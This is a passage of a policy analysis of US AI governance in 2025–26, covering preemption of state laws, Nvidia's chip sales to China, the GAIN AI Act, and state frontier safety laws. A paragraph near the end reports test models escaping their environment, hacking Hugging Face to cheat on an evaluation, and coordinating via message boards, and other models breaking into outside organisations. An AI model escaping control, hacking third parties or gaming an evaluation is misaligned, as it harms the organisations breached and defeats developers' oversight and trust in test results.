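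CCIA gave the largest figure in the debate, estimating that a ten-year pause on state laws would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. According to S&P Global (2025), the savings would come from cheaper procurement and from extra tax revenue as AI raised productivity. The estimate therefore does not measure developers' compliance costs, and much of it depends on how far state laws would limit those productivity gains, which is the point in dispute.

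Having to report separately to all fifty states would probably not decide a race with China. BIS's 2024 estimate implies 333 hours per company, so reporting to fifty states would take about 16,700 hours a year, or roughly eight full-time employees. The trade groups thought BIS's figure was far too low. If it were ten times higher, the work would take about 83 employees, who would cost $33 million a year at $400,000 each. A company that only just met the spending test for the FRONTIER Act's top tier would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so the reports would add about 1%.

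This leaves out the burdens that developers have better reason to fear. If one state required a three-month test, developers might have to delay every American release until it was finished, and hiring more lawyers would not help. Two states could also impose contradictory duties. No state has yet done either to frontier developers, but a company planning several years ahead cannot be sure that none will. Filing fifty reports would also burden a small company much more than OpenAI, although the existing frontier laws put their heaviest duties on large developers.

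Alvarez objects on different grounds, writing that technology companies also complained about a patchwork of state privacy laws, then opposed the federal privacy bills that would have replaced it. AI developers have a similar record up to the end of 2025, when most of the large ones backed a moratorium with no federal rules. The comparison fits OpenAI less well after that.

There is also a democratic argument for preemption, separate from cost and China. Almost every frontier developer does business in New York and California, so either state can in practice set the rules for the whole country. Two Republican congressmen, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, complained that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator". Voters in Ohio have no say in New York's laws. A single federal law would solve that problem, but a moratorium would only have stopped New York from acting and left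 Ohio's voters without a rule of their own.

### Preemption in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws, and the three thresholds remain in state law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the bill has not become law.

The November midterm elections changed what a preemption bill is likely to contain. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Trahan is rewriting the bill around "floor preemption". As Broadband Breakfast describes it, state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force, and weaker ones would be preempted. California could then lower its threshold to 10^25 operations and keep enforcing it, if the lower threshold counted as more protective. Floor preemption would do very little for companies whose main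 complaint is that state laws differ.

Such a bill would still need Republican support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most legislation requires, and that Trump could veto any bill that passed.

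## Nvidia against the model developers: the H20, the GAIN AI Act and the H200

The White House could allow or block AI chip sales to China without Congress, though it needed Congress to override state AI laws. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. That summer it agreed to allow them again in return for a share of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of the H200, which is almost seven times as fast as the H20. Nvidia lobbied for the sales, and Anthropic argued against them. In autumn 2025, Microsoft and Amazon joined Anthropic in supporting the GAIN AI Act, which would have made Nvidia serve American customers first.

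### The three decisions

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported that officials worried that the H20's fast connections to other chips could make it useful in a supercomputer. The order also covered AMD's MI308. A month earlier, Anthropic had called the H20 a "loophole" and asked the administration to close it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025).

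Because of the order, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter, about 12% of its data-centre revenue.

In July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant the licences after all. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. At the H20's earlier rate of sales, Nvidia would have paid about $690 million a quarter. The deal was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also gave the government a financial reason to approve sales that it had just stopped on security grounds.

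President Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that the government would take 25% and that only "approved customers" could buy. This time the government found a safer way to collect the money, through a 25% duty on importing certain advanced chips into the United States, described in Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the Bureau of Industry and Security requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment before it leaves for China. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States, where they incur the duty.

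### How the chips differ

An AI chip has to do arithmetic and move data in and out of its memory. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but moves data nearly as fast as the H200.

| | H20 | H200 | Limit for case-by-case review, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second at 16-bit precision | 148 trillion | 989 trillion | |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | about 2,400 | about 15,800 | under 21,000 |
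| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB per second | 4,800 GB per second | under 6,500 GB per second |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | none |

Arithmetic speed matters most for initial training, because the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the model's parameters from memory. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100s that trained Llama 3.1. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16,384 H200s could therefore repeat that training run in a little over two months, while the same number of H20s would take about 15 months at the same percentage.

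Memory bandwidth matters more when a model writes an answer, because the model produces one token at a time and has to read all its parameters for each one. A model with 40 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 80 GB. An H20 can read that much data 50 times a second, so a single user would get at most 50 tokens per second. On an H200 the limit would be 60, which is only 20% higher.

The gap widens when a chip serves many users, because it can produce a token for each user every time it reads the parameters. Each token takes about 80 billion operations, so the H20's arithmetic speed limits it to 1,850 tokens per second, which it reaches at 37 users. The H200 reaches its limit of about 12,400 tokens per second at about 206 users. Real systems also have to read a record of each conversation from memory, which makes bandwidth more important than it is in this calculation.

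The H20's high memory bandwidth made it useful for reinforcement learning, and Anthropic cited this use in March as its reason for restricting the chip. Developers were starting to spend heavily on that kind of training in early 2025. The H200 is also good at initial training, so its approval was a much larger concession than the H20 reversal.

### Amodei's case for the controls

DeepSeek's R1 made many people doubt the chip controls in January 2025, since a Chinese company seemed to have matched American models cheaply. Amodei replied that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of reaching a given level of performance about fourfold every year. DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, came out well after the American models it resembled, and he estimated that it would have needed about twice the computing to match them. He therefore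 considered a training cost one-eighth of theirs normal.

He also argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce demand for chips, because developers spend the savings on better models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips, which American companies would have. If China had them too, he argued, it could put more of its talent and industry into military uses and perhaps take the lead. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would be ahead for a time, and might stay ahead by using AI to build better AI.

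DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20. Amodei put their cost at about $1 billion and was not very worried about smuggling at that scale. He thought a country could hide purchases of that size, but not purchases of $100 billion.

Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies. Three months later, Anthropic told the government that chip restrictions were DeepSeek's main constraint. Both statements can be right, because 50,000 chips were plenty for the models of 2024 but far too few for the ones Amodei expected next. R1 was therefore weak evidence for either side.

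Anthropic's April figures suggest how much the H200 decision mattered. The company assumed that chip performance doubles every two years, and projected that by 2027 a country using older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. Performance takes almost seven years to increase tenfold at that rate, so the projection fits a developer limited to chips from about 2020. The H200 first shipped in 2024, so a developer with enough H200s would pay about three times as much in 2027 as one with the newest chips.

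In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that democracies could use a lead in AI to make it safer. The January essay was about power and did not mention this. Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model, and he thought they might need several more years. If chip controls kept democracies a year or two ahead, he wrote, they could "spend" some of that lead on this research before building the most powerful systems.

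This is a good reason for someone worried about AI safety to support chip controls, but it fits badly with the January essay, since a country cannot use the same lead both to slow down for safety and to pull further ahead. The argument also leaves out competition between American companies. OpenAI has little reason to slow down for interpretability if Google will not, however far behind China is. A domestic measure, such as a law or an agreement, would have to make them all wait, so the safety argument for chip controls is much stronger with domestic rules than without them.

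### Huang's case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, thought that keeping American chips out of China would mostly help Huawei. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him telling the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia's absence would not stop demand and that Huawei was already building AI data centres in other countries. Nvidia added that half of the world's AI researchers were in China. If they wrote their software for American chips, China would depend on American technology, and much of what they built would run best on Nvidia hardware elsewhere too. In April 2026 Huang was still saying that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

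Nvidia would have earned more if Washington had accepted this argument, but officials with no financial stake in the company could believe it too. According to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), Trump approved the H200 because he concluded that Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

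Anthropic made the opposite case six days before the announcement. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that the administration should resist pressure to allow H200-class sales. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American designers probably had about a hundred times as many made.

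Trump's and Chhabra's views of Huawei are compatible. Linking more chips together can make up for weaker ones, though this uses more electricity, and Chhabra himself said that China added over ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. Huawei could therefore build a system that matches Nvidia's without being able to build many such systems.

The effect of Nvidia's sales on Huawei depends largely on what was holding Huawei back. If Huawei could already sell every chip it made, banning Nvidia would not help it sell more, and allowing Nvidia to sell would only give China more computing power. Chhabra thought Huawei was in this position, because China could not buy the Dutch company ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines and struggled to produce good chips in volume without them. If Huawei was instead short of customers or money, competition from Nvidia would hurt it.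 Huang's argument is stronger over a decade than over two years, because a protected market gives Huawei and its suppliers revenue and practice that should eventually improve their output.

Chhabra also doubted that China would ever let itself depend on American chips. He expected China to use them only until its own chips were good enough, then push foreign suppliers out, as he said it had done with 5G equipment.

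### What happened to the H200s

Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) reported that Beijing had told Chinese companies not to use American technology even before the H200 approval. By January 2026, David Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the chip, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). The US government was more eager for the sales to go ahead, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler pressed his staff to approve them faster.

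The United States eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five days. Their combined computing power is half of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

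Some chips did reach China. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. On 17 November it said that it had stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive the week before, after Huang resigned, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

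Huang's prediction about dependence has held up poorly so far. China's government turned away most of the hundreds of thousands of American chips the country had the chance to buy, although Chinese companies wanted more computing power. Huang could answer that Beijing learned from the bans not to rely on American suppliers, and the H20 reversals probably made it more wary. But China had been investing in its own chip industry for more than a decade, so it probably would have wanted independence anyway.

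The same events count against part of Amodei's case. He had written that well-enforced export controls were the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips, but in 2026 Beijing's import policy was also keeping some out. His claim that chips are China's main constraint has held up better. If Huawei had been able to supply enough good chips, Chinese companies would have had little reason to want H200s. Beijing seems to have accepted slower AI development for now to build a stronger chip industry, and it is too early to tell whether that will work.

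### "Tall tales" and smuggling cases

The argument between Nvidia and Anthropic became personal in the spring of 2025. In a post on the AI Diffusion Rule, Anthropic mentioned smugglers who hid processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed chips with live lobsters. Nvidia answered that American companies should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" that way, and accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI. Anthropic told Nolan that national security was bigger than any one company's interests.

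Both smuggling stories were true but weak evidence. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia denies chip smuggling claims involving fake pregnancies*, the false belly held 202 PC processors, and the lobster story came from Hong Kong, where customs officers arrested two people in 2023 with 70 graphics cards and 617 pounds of lobsters. Nvidia was right that nobody would smuggle a rack of AI servers under clothing. But Anthropic had also cited the $390 million server case in Singapore, which Nvidia's joke did not address.

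Later cases supported Anthropic's main point. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, US prosecutors unsealed a smuggling case involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. Fortune (2026) described a growing list of cases. In one, court records allege that three people conspired to smuggle chips, and that one wrote to another that nobody could use their messages as evidence because they were only talking.

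$160 million buys about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. A cluster of that size would take a year and a half to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Amodei had said that smuggling could supply tens of thousands of chips but not millions, and a case like this is well below that limit. The stock of H200s waiting legally in Hong Kong was more than a hundred times larger, so by late 2026 licensing policy mattered more than any one smuggling ring.

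### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was the lead sponsor of the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-sponsored it. According to Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips*, the bill would have required chip vendors to certify, before selling to China or another country of concern, that they had offered the chips to American buyers first and had no backlog of American orders. The Senate attached the bill to its version of the NDAA, which it passed on 9 October 2025.

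Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Congress* (2025) called the GAIN AI Act pragmatic and pro-innovation. The bill's supporters only had to show that Americans should not have to wait behind Chinese companies for chips, not that a particular chip would be dangerous if China had it. The bill also looked less like a ban, since Nvidia could sell to China once it had served all its American customers.

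The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reports that Nvidia called this unnecessary interference in the market. The Semiconductor Industry Association also opposed the bill. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compared it to the AI Diffusion Rule and objected that it would cover even older chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. This is a fair objection to a right of first refusal, because few American companies would want an H20. But making H20s uses manufacturing capacity that could produce better chips, so the shortage the sponsors worried about could be real even if no American tried to buy one.

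The White House also opposed the bill. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported in September that Sacks was urging Republican senators to drop it and that the administration feared it would undermine plans to sell American chips around the world. Officials also pointed out that the Commerce Department could already refuse licences. But the bill's supporters wanted a limit that the department could not waive, and the department's policy had changed quickly that summer.

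### What the bill offered its backers

Besides priority for chips, the bill would have let large American companies that qualified as "trusted entities" send chips abroad without a licence. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025) says that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favoured this clause. It would have been most useful to cloud providers, since BIS still required licences to send advanced chips to some of the countries where they wanted to build, including Gulf states.

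Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China* carries a Reuters summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the companies' positions. Reuters could not confirm the details.

| Company | What it stood to gain | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nothing, and it could lose Chinese sales | Opposed |
| Microsoft | Priority for chips, easier exports to its own data centres | Supported publicly |
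| Amazon | The same | Its cloud unit supported it privately |
| Anthropic | More computing power from its cloud suppliers | Supported |
| Google | Easier exports, though it relied mostly on its own TPUs | None |
| Meta | Priority for chips | None |
| OpenAI | More computing power from its cloud suppliers | None apparent |

A company could support the GAIN AI Act for its own supply of chips, for American security or for both, so it is hard to judge its motive without looking at its record on controls that offered it nothing. Microsoft's record points to commercial interest. In the spring of 2025, The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) reported that Microsoft had sided with Nvidia in pressing for a complete overhaul of the export rules. Those rules limited Microsoft's own data centres abroad. Microsoft later backed the GAIN AI Act, which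 would have limited Nvidia and made Microsoft's exports easier. Both positions would have helped Microsoft's cloud business.

Amazon is harder to judge because it said so little in public. It may not have wanted to anger Nvidia, its main supplier of AI chips, which would also explain why its cloud unit spoke only to Senate staff.

Anthropic had wanted to stop H20 sales since January 2025, long before the GAIN AI Act proposed giving American buyers priority for chips. When it testified against H200 sales in December, it did not mention the Act and argued for refusing the sales altogether. It had also given up some revenue in September, when it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Chhabra presented this as putting security ahead of profit, then asked Congress to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry, which would have stopped those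 customers from moving to OpenAI. Even so, Anthropic did not need to turn customers away first if it cared only about its chip supply.

Simple commercial interest does not easily explain why Google and Meta took no position. Meta bought mostly Nvidia chips and would have benefited from priority over Chinese buyers, but the benefit may have been too small to be worth a fight. If Nvidia had replaced all its H20 sales in early 2025 with chips for other customers, those customers would have received about 13% more by dollar value. By the autumn, Nvidia's official exports to China had paused, so there was little left to redirect. The licence exemption may have mattered more than priority to Microsoft and Amazon, and Meta had no cloud business that needed it. Google did have one, so its silence is harder to explain.

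OpenAI had asked the White House in March to keep strict controls on China and perhaps extend them, so the bill should have appealed to it for both security and commercial reasons. OpenAI may have stayed silent because Nvidia had announced plans in September to invest up to $100 billion in it. But Anthropic argued against H200 sales in the Senate two weeks after Nvidia agreed in November to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

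The House had left the GAIN AI Act out of its version of the defence bill, the NDAA. By early December, negotiators were not expected to restore it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*, and the final bill did not include it. Trump approved H200 exports the same month.

The H200 rule of January 2026 kept part of the idea by protecting American orders. It also bars exporters from diverting factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users, which addresses the H20 problem more directly than a right of first refusal. Amazon and Microsoft therefore got something close to the priority they had wanted, but without the licence exemption, and BIS can rewrite the rule without Congress's approval.

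## State frontier safety laws: SB 53, the RAISE Act and OpenAI's reversal

California, New York and Illinois passed laws with training-run thresholds while Washington argued over Nvidia's sales to China. Most of the large developers had wanted Congress to block such thresholds. The three laws require less of developers than the vetoed SB 1047. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom for a way to avoid such state rules, but a year later it asked California to make its law stricter.

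### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to develop a policy for frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Senator Wiener's new bill followed the group's advice and relied mainly on disclosure.

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) classifies developers by training compute and revenue. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by counting only the first stage of training. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

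Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about the results and how they protect unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, since internal use can begin months before release.

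Under SB 53, each developer sets its own standard for which tests to run and which results should stop a release. If the developer breaks that standard, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer may weaken the standard as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 1047 would have banned unreasonably risky releases regardless of the developer's own standard.

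SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one way. SB 1047's largest penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat, but SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for a missing report or a broken commitment even when nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic objected to enforcement before harm in 2024, but it probably minded SB 53 less because the state would be enforcing the company's own safety plan.

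The revenue test misses start-ups that fund large training runs with investors' money instead of sales. A run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million. Recursive Superintelligence, a company founded by former researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, raised $650 million in 2026, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. A company with that much money and little revenue could pay for four such runs and still not need a safety framework. It would have to file the short report and any incident reports with California, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. SB 1047 would have covered the same company because its second test was the cost of training.

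### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill. Transformer reports that the original version required third-party audits, which legislators removed after industry opposition, and Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve* describes an industry campaign to kill the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and later signed an amendment that brought it closer to SB 53. The original law used compute to decide which developers were large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

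The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same 10^26 and $500 million tests as California's law and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the system. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts and paid its share of the office's costs. This slightly resembles the licence that Altman proposed in 2023, but a developer does not have to show that its model is safe to file. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

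Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits and the safety frameworks become mandatory in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

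| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Same |
| Size test | Over $100 million in training compute | Over $500 million in revenue, for the main duties | Same as California | Same as California |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly | No | No | Yearly |
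| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, complained that auditors in Illinois would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports a different concern from Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped to shape the bill. He points out that the auditor checks only whether a company followed its framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass and still release something dangerous. This also partly answers TechNet, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised takes much less judgment than deciding whether those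 tests were good enough, at least if the promises are specific.

### Anthropic and OpenAI on SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, while trade groups including the Chamber of Progress were lobbying against it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. The company would have preferred a federal law but said that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on one. It contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Amodei made the same point in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, saying that precise tests would soon have become outdated.

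Like Amodei's federal transparency proposal that June, the endorsement required little change from Anthropic. The company said it already followed the practices the bill required, and argued that the law would stop competitors from cutting back on safety and disclosure to get ahead. That could be both a sincere safety argument and a commercial one, since a company that already pays for such work gains when its rivals have to do the same. But Anthropic also wanted the bill to make developers disclose more about their tests and to let regulators update the rules, since a threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models. The final law only has a state department recommend new definitions each year, and the legislature would have to adopt them.

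*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI's letter to Newsom of 11 August, did not name SB 53. It proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with the state's rules if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating frontier models. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code and had already committed to working with CAISI, so it would have qualified almost immediately.

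The EU code would have been a reasonable substitute in some respects. According to Lehane, its requirements were similar to many of those California was considering, and following one set of rules is cheaper than following two. An agreement with CAISI was a much weaker alternative. It could give the government useful access to a model, but a developer could sign one without publishing anything, and publication was the main purpose of California's bill. OpenAI (2025), in a post about the letter, also asked the state to spare small developers, writing that "large firms can absorb those costs" while new companies often cannot.

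California gave OpenAI very little of what it asked for. SB 53 lets the state accept a federal standard in place of its own only for incident reporting, and only if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter. Companies cannot follow the EU code in place of the state's rules.

### The Illinois liability bill

A version of OpenAI's proposal appeared in Illinois six months later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have let developers meet its conditions for protection from liability partly by accepting the EU requirements or signing a federal testing agreement. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol, would not have been liable for a "critical harm" unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms were those that killed or seriously injured at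 least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or certain conduct by the model.

The protection covered only harms above those limits. If a developer carelessly released a model that killed 200 people, the developer could have avoided liability by showing that it had been merely careless and had met the publishing conditions. The families of 20 people killed in the same way could still have sued under the ordinary rules.

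OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026. A spokesperson said the bill focused on reducing serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quoted two law professors who also criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said the law does not usually require victims of highly dangerous activities to prove intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for very weak requirements.

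In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability protection. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team said in written testimony that OpenAI had backed SB 3444 as a step towards common safety standards and had been silent on liability. That account is hard to accept, because the bill required developers to publish only as a condition of the protection, so a developer that did not want the protection could have ignored the safety provisions. The bill's sponsor had also called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer.

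In the same testimony, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which Anthropic already supported. Transformer thought this was the first time OpenAI had backed third-party audits in a state bill. Altman had asked for outside audits in 2023, so OpenAI was partly returning to an earlier position.

### From accepting state laws to asking for more

On 15 July, Lehane (2026) named the new policy "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. States would pass matching laws that Congress could later turn into a national standard. He praised all three state laws but warned against "policy creep", and he did not want states to conduct technical reviews of models or manage major national security risks. OpenAI now supported compute-based duties on itself, as long as they were roughly the same in each state.

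Later that month, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic said its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. Meta disclosed a similar incident. In August, OpenAI staff revealed that the escaped models had coordinated through message boards. OpenAI also announced that a new model, Astra, had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and it paused some internal work on Astra until it had better security.

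None of the breakouts triggered California's SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain why. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model can break into another company's servers without meeting the criteria for either kind of incident.

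On 21 August OpenAI asked California to fill this gap. It wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models escaping their developers' own controls. The request matched the Hugging Face incident so closely that the incident very probably prompted it. OpenAI had already tightened its own monitoring, so it was asking the state to require something it had begun to do, much as Anthropic had done with SB 53.

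Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorsed four more California bills on 9 September. The legislature had already passed them, and they were on their way to Newsom:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would create registration and independence rules for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 would require age checks, risk assessments and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use.
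- AB 1864 would make companies that synthesise genes, or make the equipment for it, follow federal screening standards.

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". As he describes them, only SB 1119 would put substantial new duties on a company like OpenAI. AB 1864 would regulate gene-synthesis companies, and the other two concern the people who check AI developers. OpenAI therefore gave up less by endorsing the four bills than it might seem, although better auditors would make it harder to satisfy audit laws like Illinois's with a superficial audit.

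The jump in capabilities plausibly explains what OpenAI did in August and September, but it explains less about the company's endorsement of audits in May, two months before the breakouts. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed legislators that spring, and OpenAI may have shared their concern. But OpenAI had also just received heavy criticism over SB 3444. Transformer suggested that OpenAI might have a new appreciation of the stakes or that Lehane might be "reading the room", and the timing fits both.

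Lehane's September post also says that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act. That was true by 2026, but *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025.

### Would stricter rules protect OpenAI from competitors?

Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's August request could create a regulatory "moat". Having to pay for monitoring technology, safety staff and review committees, which OpenAI already had, would slow new developers down. Kimura also thought that increasingly capable models might need such protections, and saw no contradiction between these two views.

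Lehane offered a reply in his September post, though he was writing about federal rules. He wanted them to bind only the "handful" of well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems, and to exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. OpenAI similarly asked California in 2025 to spare small developers. SB 53's revenue test already achieves most of this, so adding monitoring to the duties of large developers would not affect a typical start-up. OpenAI did not make clear in its LinkedIn post whether the new duties would apply to all frontier developers or only the large ones.

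Kimura's argument is stronger for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue. If the staff and committees cost $25 million a year, that would be 5% of the company's revenue but only 0.1% for a competitor earning $25 billion. Monitoring should be less of a barrier, because a company that trains less has less to monitor. OpenAI said that its safeguards had used meaningful amounts of compute and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so this advantage would come with drawbacks for OpenAI too.

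## The federal frameworks OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published rival plans for a federal law on frontier AI eight days apart in June 2026. Both plans would require outside testing of the companies' own models, whereas OpenAI had offered only a voluntary partnership fifteen months earlier. Both companies also wanted tighter chip controls. The plans differ most on which developers the law should cover and whether the government could stop a dangerous model.

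The White House had acted first, issuing an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 1 June. OpenAI called it an important step forward. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step but wanted the government to do more. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) found it hard to see a coherent strategy in an administration that had removed oversight in January 2025 and was turning to drastic state powers by June 2026.

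### The two plans

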